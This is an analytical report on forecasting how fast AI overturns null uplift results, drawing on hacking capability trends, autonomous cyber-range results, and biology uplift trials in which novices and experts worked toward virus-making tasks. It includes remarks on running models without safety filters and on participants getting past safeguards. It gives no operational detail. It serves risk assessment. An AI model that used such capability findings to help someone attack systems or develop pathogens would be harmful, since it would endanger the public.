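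Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions with Claude to project how much AI could speed up different fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives its main estimates. If current AI were widely adopted, scientific output could rise to 1.96 times its present level in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI did all the non-physical work, output could rise 15 to 16 times in some fields, but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

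By the simple arithmetic, someone who spends 40% of their time on physical work could speed up at most 2.5 times. Anthropic's figure is probably higher because it assumes a constant research budget, so a laboratory that saves money on analysis can pay for more experiments. These are projections, not measured gains, and they leave out some of the cost of equipment and materials. Still, they suggest that laboratory research could speed up a lot despite a physical bottleneck, even if much less than computing.

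### Forecasts for driverless cars

Driving is a physical task with a long record of forecasts. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in commercial ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. All three forecasts were wrong. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford's main driverless-car venture closed in 2022.

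Self-driving cars did eventually work on a large scale. By November 2026, Waymo's cars operated in 13 areas of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). They gave more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 for human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million miles also favoured Waymo, which had 1.28 crashes per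 million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, its second such halt that year.

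The early forecasts failed partly because a good demonstration is much easier to produce than a reliable service. A car has to handle rare situations such as roadworks over millions of miles, and a single mistake can kill someone. A person misusing AI in a laboratory may be able to fail several times before succeeding, so the delay in biology could be shorter than it was for driverless cars. On the other hand, every Waymo car adds driving data that engineers can use to improve the whole fleet, and few laboratory tasks produce data on that scale.

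Another difference is that a driverless car has to replace the driver, while a chatbot can advise a novice who can already see and use their hands. AI could therefore give some uplift in a laboratory before any robot could do the work.

### What robots can do now

Robots would matter more if AI had to do the physical work itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on real Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. However, a production line is more predictable than most workplaces, and the robot did one kind of job.

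A 4% failure rate also matters more over a long procedure than on one short task. If a procedure had 20 steps, each with a 96% success rate, and any failure ruined the result, the robot would complete it only 44% of the time. It would do better if it could notice and correct its mistakes, as coding agents often do, but some physical mistakes cannot be undone.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is notable for a model not built specifically for robotics, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes handling real objects difficult. Neither test repeated an earlier failure with a newer model, so neither provides a lag between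 failure and success that a forecaster could apply to laboratory work.

### When the arithmetic misleads

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that AI changes only the time spent on advice. But better advice can also prevent failed attempts, which reduces the total physical work even though each attempt takes just as long.

Suppose each attempt at a project takes ten days, three to get advice and seven for physical work, and 20% of attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, a person needs five on average to succeed once. The table compares instant advice of the same quality with instant advice that also raises the success rate to 50%.

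| | Length of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time to success | Chance of success within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 days | 20% | 50 days | 49% |
| Instant advice | 7 days | 20% | 35 days | 59% |
| Instant and better advice | 7 days | 50% | 14 days | 94% |

Instant advice alone cuts the average time to 70% of the original, as the simple arithmetic predicts. Better advice cuts it to 28% and reduces the physical work from 35 days to 14. The last column matters for uplift trials, which usually give participants a fixed time and count how many succeed. A lower failure rate can change that count much more than a modest time saving, which may barely affect it.

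Drug research may be an example. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, so researchers would need to test about three to five, on average, to find one that did. How much laboratory work this saves depends on how often other methods succeed. It also depends on having people who can run the tests competently, and they would not gain that skill from better designs.

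The simple arithmetic can also overestimate the gains from AI, because it assumes that AI leaves the later steps unchanged. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers spent longer on code after agents were introduced and sent more of it back. Similarly, an AI that gives a novice plausible but wrong instructions could cause additional failed attempts, each requiring the full amount of physical work.

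The third row of the table also depends on why attempts fail. A better model could prevent many failures caused by choosing the wrong method or misreading a result, but it may do little to prevent those caused by poor handling.

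## How fast the reversals came, and how the cases were picked

Premise 2 is that later models overturned the early findings, often quickly. To check how quickly, a forecaster has to date the models that failed and the first models that succeeded. Publication dates are easier to find but can be very misleading. RAND published its hacking trial and the retest four weeks apart, but the trial's newest chatbots, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, dated from August 2025, while the retest measured what AI could do in April 2026. By model date, the lag was up to eight months.

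The size of this error varies by study. Meta published its hacking trial in the same month it released the model, so publication dates give a lag of 23 months and model dates give at most 21. A lag between publication dates partly reflects how long researchers take to write up their work.

For each case, the table gives the time between the newest models that fell short and the first models shown to do better. It includes negative results as well as null ones, and leaves out biology because the question is whether results in the other fields can be used to predict what happens there.

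| Case | Newest models that fell short | First models shown to overturn it | Lag | Kind of reversal | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: RAND's trial | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (tested April 2026) | Up to 8 months | AI did the task alone | Yes |
| Hacking: Meta's trial | Llama 3 405B (July 2024) | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | 13–21 months | AI did a similar task alone | No |
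| Hacking: AISI's range The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos (April 2026) | Up to 2 months | Newer agent passed | Yes |
| Programming: METR's first trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | None clearly | None yet | Repeat was inconclusive | Nearly |
| Mathematics: olympiad proofs | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind models (July 2025) | Up to 2 months | AI passed a similar exam | No |
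| Medicine: diagnosis trial | GPT-4 (2023) | None | None yet | No retest | – |
| Forecasting: against always answering 50% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Up to 2 years | AI did better on other questions | No |
| Forecasting: against professionals | Bots of April–June 2025 | Bots of spring 2026 | Up to 1 year | Newer bots came close to level | Same format, new questions |
| Software: finished work at firms | Agents in use up to March 2026 | None | None yet | Still stands | – |

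Six of the nine cases have a lag between the null result and a later success, and in all six the success came from AI working without a human user. None of the cases includes a repeat uplift trial, with newer models and the same kind of participants, that found a clear gain. METR (2026) came closest with its second programming trial, but the confidence intervals included zero.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on programmers less directly (Kwa 2026). He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, that increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. If this result counted as a reversal of METR's first trial, the lag would be roughly 14 to 16 months. But the calculation assumes that each line of code is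 as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Demirer and colleagues found that agents added far more code than finished software, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption.

### Dating a reversal

A reversal happens sometime between the last test a model failed and the first test a model passed, so RAND's eight months is an upper limit on how long the reversal took. Counting only to the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 lowers that limit to six months, and an earlier model might have solved the challenges if anyone had tested it.

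On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% at its launch in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Peters, 2025). These results suggest that an agent built on the November model might have solved many of RAND's challenges, which would make the lag about three months. The lag could even be zero for the easier challenges, because nobody ran the trial's own models as agents.

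Meta's trial gives only a range for the time to reversal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, dates from July 2024. Aguirre and colleagues still found generally insignificant uplift with the best chatbots of August 2025, 13 months later. By April 2026, 21 months after Llama 3, agents were solving RAND's challenges. The reversal therefore seems to have taken between 13 and 21 months, or between 13 and 19 if one counts to the release of Opus 4.6.

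Both ends of this range are uncertain. RAND's trial could have missed a moderate benefit, so AI may have become useful to novices before August 2025. The upper end relies on agents that solved RAND's challenges, not Meta's, and worked without a novice. If a reversal requires a significant gain for people under Meta's original trial design, the range has no upper limit, because nobody has repeated that trial.

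Infrequent testing also makes reversals look later than they were. If researchers test every six months, and a model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any time, they will record the change three months late on average. Trials with human participants add a second delay, because the models used are often several months old by the time the last participant finishes.

The lag also depends on whether a company controls access to the model. Most of the models in the table belong to companies that can monitor users and refuse requests. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer ones. That puts it four to seven months behind the best models. So a model that anyone could download probably reached the level of RAND's retest about ten months after August 2025.

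### Doubling times

Testing many models over time gives a better measure of how fast AI capabilities improve than a handful of reversals does. Most such tests use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 50% of the time. Some require 80% instead. If the horizon grows by the same factor each year, a single doubling time describes the trend.

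For hacking, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the horizon doubled about every eight months. It gave this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace could have been faster. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 tasks with help from ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using a language model's estimates of how long the problems take humans.

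| Source | Kind of task | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Since early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | Up to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
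| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | Machine learning | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months |

The recent estimates agree fairly well, and AISI's 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster pace, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

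A doubling time does not give a lag by itself. If a model has a horizon *h* and a test requires a horizon *H*, the wait is

lag = doubling time × log₂(*H*/*h*).

Suppose a test needs a horizon of eight hours. A model with a horizon of four hours is one doubling short, so its successors should pass in about five months at AISI's newer pace, or eight at the older one. A model with a horizon of one hour is three doublings short, so the wait is 14 or 24 months. The same steady progress can therefore overturn one null result within months and another only after two years. Researchers can rarely tell from a null result how soon it will be overturned, because complete failure looks much the same whether the model was close to passing or far from it.

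Measuring that distance is harder than measuring the trend. Peters put the best models' hacking horizon at six minutes in June 2025, while AISI put it at over an hour by mid-2025. The two used different tasks, and Peters gave each model a single attempt and relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times. At doubling times of 4.7 to 8 months, a tenfold disagreement about the horizon changes a forecast by 16 to 27 months, far more than a disagreement over whether the doubling time is five months or six.

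A model's measured horizon also depends on how much computing it is allowed. Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and found a horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the same model's horizon was 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

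### Sudden results from steady progress

Steady improvement can still produce an abrupt change on a pass-fail test. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, failing any step ends it, and each new generation of models halves the chance of failing a step.

| Chance of failing a step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1% | 11% |
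| 10% | 8 | 12% | 73% |
| 5% | 12 | 36% | 99% |
| 2.5% | 15 | 60% | Over 99% |

The average number of steps rises by three or four each time. But a yes-or-no test of whether any model has ever finished the attack will probably give "no" for the first generation and "yes" for the second. AISI's results on The Last Ones look similar. Mythos completed only six more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, but it was the first model to finish the attack.

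The scoring rule can change the date of a reversal. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds on each of its simulated networks at least once in 16 attempts, while many other tests use the average success rate across single attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would have about an 81% chance of passing the first kind of test and would score about 10% on the second.

Results also change more abruptly when a test consists of one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model's average over many tasks can rise smoothly while its results on individual tasks go straight from constant failure to constant success.

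AISI's Zero Energy range is a single network, so results there could go straight from GPT-5.6 Sol's constant failure to GPT-6 Astra's constant success. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The change was smaller on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks designed by Irregular, which found that average success rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. That is still a large gain, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already completing a fair share of the attacks.

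Earlier scores on the same benchmark had been rising. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of attempts and Mythos completed 29.2%. A forecaster who followed these scores would have found the result on Zero Energy less surprising than one who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on it.

Trials of people have a similar threshold, because readers tend to sort results into significant and not significant. In a trial with 78 people per group and a 20% success rate without AI, an observed gain of 10 percentage points would not be significant, but a gain of 20 points would be. If AI's real benefit grew steadily from 10 points to 20 between two such trials, the headlines would probably change from "no uplift" to "uplift".

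Some jumps are real. Mythos, for example, stood out even on Epoch AI's combined index, which smooths out the effects of any single test. A forecaster can check whether a jump was real by looking for partial scores, such as steps completed, success rates over many tasks, or how far participants got before they stopped. If those scores were already rising before the reversal, the pass-or-fail result exaggerated how abrupt the change was.

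### Null results that nobody retested

People have little reason to mention a null result that still stands, such as the failure of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's hardest challenges. Analysts who gather examples from memory or news coverage will therefore find too many reversals, and the fast ones will be the easiest to find because a result overturned within months makes a better story.

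A fair sample would include null results regardless of whether they later reversed. Researchers could collect every study from 2023 and 2024 that tested whether AI could do a task or help people with it and found no significant effect. They would have to search developers' reports as well as journals, because companies often publish such findings when they release a model, as Meta did with Llama 3. They would then follow each result for the same length of time and record whether it was overturned, confirmed or never retested. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a reversal. In the table of lags, three of the nine cases count as reversals if the later test must be the same or nearly the same as the first, and six do if a different test is enough.

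The untested cases can greatly change the answer. In a hypothetical sample of 20 null results, each followed for 24 months, later models overturn six, after 4, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20 months. Another four still hold when retested at 24 months, and nobody retests the remaining ten.

| Treatment of the sample | Share overturned within 24 months | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the six reversals | 100% | 9 months |
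| Drop the ten untested results | 60% | 17 months |
| Treat the untested results as still standing | 30% | More than 24 months |
| Assume newer models would overturn all the untested results | 80% | Depends on when |

The first row is close to the result of arguing from a list of famous reversals. The next two rows are based on the same 20 results and differ only in the assumption about tests that never took place, yet the estimated chance of reversal is twice as high in one as in the other.

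Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a study early. They usually handle it with survival analysis, which counts each patient only for as long as someone was observing them. Applied to null results, the method counts a finding as standing only until its last test. A result that nobody retested then adds no information about the lag, so the estimate is sound only if the retested cases resemble the others.

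The retested cases are probably not representative of early null results, because researchers retest where it is cheap. The retest by Sperisen and colleagues cost far less than a second laboratory trial would, which helps explain why no one has repeated the study behind biology's largest null result. Retested cases therefore come disproportionately from work that agents can do on a computer, where reversals are likely to be fastest. Dropping the untested cases would make reversals in general look more common and faster than they are.

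There is also a bias in the other direction. Some null results aren't retested because people are already convinced they are out of date. It would be misleading, for example, to count METR's first programming trial as a result that held up, since the trial became harder to repeat partly because the tools had improved. For predictions about physical work, though, the bias towards cheap computer tests is probably the larger problem.

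Lags from old and new cases are also hard to compare. A null result from early 2026 that has reversed by December must have a lag of less than a year, while one from 2023 could have taken three years. In the table of lags, the two shortest come from models of 2025 and 2026, and the two longest from models of 2023 and 2024. Reversals may be speeding up, which would fit the shorter doubling times. But the same pattern would appear even if the pace had never changed, because recent null results with long lags would not have reversed yet.

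### What a handful of related cases can support

Even if someone had drawn six null results at random and all six had reversed, the true reversal rate could still be as low as about 61%, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but the six here are closely related. Three of the six lags come from hacking, two of those three depend on the same retest, and a few companies made most of the models. One improvement in training, such as better performance on long tasks, could have produced several of the reversals. If the six amount to only two independent cases, the lower limit falls to about 22%.

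The cases do support the narrower claim that a null result can reverse quickly, because one good example is enough to show that. RAND's retest shows that a null result from chatbots can be out of date within eight months on a task that an agent can complete on a computer. Before relying on such a result, a policymaker should check what newer models can do, and rerunning the test with an agent may cost very little.

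There is too little evidence to give a typical lag between a null result and its reversal. The upper limits on the lag range from two months to two years, and how far the early models fell short probably explains much of the difference. Trials in which people still do the work themselves have shown no clear reversal, so they can't be used to estimate a lag. Any forecast that biology's laboratory results will reverse within a year therefore has to be based on the timing of cases in which agents completed their tasks without a person.

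## What trials in biology have found so far

In trials of AI models from mid-2025, novices working in a laboratory completed no more of the core work with AI than with the internet alone, but novices answering biology questions at a computer did far better with several of the same models. Researchers have since tested newer models and more expert users, but almost entirely on computer-based work.

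### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks stand in for the work of making a virus, but they used only harmless substitutes.

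Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Refusals are therefore less likely to explain the result than they were in RAND's 2024 exercise. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the trial mostly tested models released before August 2025.

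Secret use of AI does not seem to have spoiled the comparison. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, and only four of the group's 76 participants later said they had used AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Leaving these four out did not change any conclusion.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference is no evidence that AI helped (p = 0.759).

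These completion rates were far lower than assumed or predicted. Active Site chose its sample size assuming that about 40% of people with AI and 19% of those without it would finish. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters predicted 27% and 12%.

### The smallest effect the trial could detect

Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than Active Site had intended. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for the difference to be significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing (a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). By a rough calculation using the trial's own statistical test, an 80% chance of detection required a true gain of about 15 percentage points, to about 22%.

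The trial could therefore easily have missed a doubling of the number of novices who finish, which could matter a great deal if many people tried. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction and a rate more than twice as high.

The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025, though the trial cannot show that AI gave no help. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and a count as low as four would be extremely unlikely.

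### Signs of partial progress

People with AI did better on measures that give credit for incomplete work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because anyone who reaches a later step in a task has also passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can be counted many times. The experts' lead on all five tasks in OpenAI's 2024 study calls for similar caution because the same people did every task.

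A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This suggests that AI helped, but with less confidence than researchers usually want.

The clearest gain was on the easiest of the core tasks, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. However, Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and attendance might have depended on how well the work was going.

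The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the probability of some benefit under this analysis is about 85%.

The pooled analysis assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so a good result on one raises the estimates for the others. It estimates a benefit of about 1.3-fold for completing all the core tasks, although the AI group did slightly worse on that measure. Pooling the tasks is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but the estimate for the hardest work partly reflects success on easier work. A 1.4-fold improvement on the internet group's completion rate would mean about nine successes per hundred people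 instead of between six and seven.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images for the AI to examine. But people who used AI more did not succeed significantly more often on the easiest core task, the only one with enough successes to check. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

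A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also found no significant difference. Researchers recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience and randomly assigned some of them to use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The results favoured the AI group, but a study this small can detect only very large effects. If each group had five people and the researchers counted how many succeeded, at least four more people would have had to succeed with AI than without it for the difference to be significant.

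### Novices answering questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect. SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. All of these were also available in Active Site's laboratory.

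Novices with AI had an adjusted accuracy of just over 17%, about three and a half times the roughly 5% for those with only the internet. The difference was reported as 4.16 times the accuracy (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The effect is large by either measure and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The odds ratio allows a rough comparison with the laboratory trial. If AI had raised the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by the same factor, about 23% of Active Site's AI group would have finished. The trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, and the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to only about 17%. Low power therefore cannot easily explain the disagreement between the two studies. Something about the laboratory work made the same generation of models less useful.

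The computer study also has weaknesses. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the six written tests. They alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability, but ten people is still a small sample, however many questions they answer. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and took the two tests that involved coding or long projects. Some people in both groups had experience testing language models, so they may have used AI better than ordinary novices would.

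AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design task on which people with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. If they are right, much of the models' value on such tasks comes from finding information, and a novice who already has a good source gains less.

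On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. The comparison therefore shows that novices with AI can produce expert-level answers, but not that they would outscore experts given the same amount of time.

Models working alone often did even better than novices with AI. On a test of practical molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. As with the doctors who had GPT-4, many participants would have done better to accept the model's answer. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. Overall, Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to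 score higher.

They also report that 89.6% of the people with AI did not indicate any trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards, because it only counts people who did not mention a problem. But refusals clearly did not prevent a large gain.

### Experts writing plans

Better models have also helped trained biologists on written tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes two trials. In the first, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

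| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written by six biologists who had only the internet. The improvement from one model to the next is less certain. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four. With groups this small, a difference of one failure could also be chance.

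No protocol was complete, and the best had two critical failures. If failures were independent and equally likely at each of the 18 points, a writer who averaged 4.3 critical failures would produce a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be about 15%. A modest further drop in errors could therefore produce the first complete protocols quite suddenly, much as steady progress in hacking led to the first complete attack. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

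In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged the results similar to those with earlier models. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group, so the trial shows what people could produce with the model but not how much the model added.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said it helped most in the fields they knew least. One expert cautioned that people may fail to notice a model's mistakes outside their own field, a problem that would be worse for novices.

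### Rising scores on biology tests

Models have kept improving on written tests since the laboratory trial. The Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's benchmark of practical troubleshooting questions, provides the longest comparison.

| Who answered | Date of the models | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | – | 5% |
| Experts with the internet | – | 22% |
| Novices with AI | Mid-2025 | 28% |
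| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% |

The first three scores come from Zhang and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 score from SecureBio, and the rest from Anthropic. Small gaps between scores mean little because the testing conditions differed. Anthropic, for example, gave its models search tools and reported the best result from several versions. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio had previously seen only one other model do so.

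SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several such tests, has also risen clearly. SecureBio says it uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. This makes the index less sensitive to the peculiarities of any one test. But its units are abstract, and no one has measured how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory for each one-point increase.

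Written tests had already been a poor guide to laboratory results once, when o3 outscored 94% of virologists but produced no significant gain in the laboratory. Moving from the 94th percentile to the 100th might remove mistakes that had held novices back, or it might make little difference if they failed for reasons the tests don't cover.

Some newer evaluations test models on more than answering questions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median expert on three tasks for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote perfect code for a laboratory robot in every run.

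OpenAI's November 2026 evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra went further, testing the model on a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks. According to a description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data without human guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and OpenAI had not yet decided what score would be worrying. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at coming up with new biological threats.

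Anthropic's June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5 also had mixed results. In a plant disease exercise with a beneficial goal, teams of general biologists outperformed teams that included specialists. Graders estimated that two people had produced in two days what would normally take 40 to 95 working days. But the model still tended to accept flawed assumptions, and Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

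Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to but below its higher danger threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's later judgment on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

For known weapons, Anthropic already applies the safeguards it would need if its models could significantly help people with basic technical training. These safeguards are a precaution and don't show that novices succeed in the laboratory. The company says it would treat Mythos 5 this way unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. A trial of mid-2025 models could not provide that evidence, because Mythos 5 was released a year later.

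### Which null results newer models have overturned

The table applies the tests used for the other fields to biology's main null results.

| Null result | Models tested | Later evidence | Same test? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's planning exercise | Two models from summer 2023 | No repeat | – | Not retested |
| OpenAI's trial, students | GPT-4 (2023) | Novices answered questions much better with mid-2025 models | No | Overturned only if a different test counts |
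| OpenAI's trial, experts | GPT-4 (2023) | Experts wrote better protocols with Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No | Overturned only if a different test counts |
| Los Alamos pilot | o1 | Active Site's trial of newer models was also null | No | Still stands, on weak evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues' long virology task | Mid-2025 models | No repeat with people | – | Not retested |
| Active Site's trial | Mid-2025 models | No repeat | – | Not retested |

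Biology has no reversals if a reversal requires repeating the same test with a newer model. Under the looser standard it has two, one for novices with a lag of up to about two years and one for experts with a lag of up to about three. The lag for experts falls to about a year and a half if OpenAI's reported result with o1-preview counts. If Marcus is right that GPT-4 was already helping experts, there was no null result for experts to begin with.

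These two reversals involved people who did better with AI, unlike those in hacking, mathematics and forecasting. Biology therefore offers better evidence than hacking that AI can improve a person's performance, at least when the task is to answer a question or write a plan.

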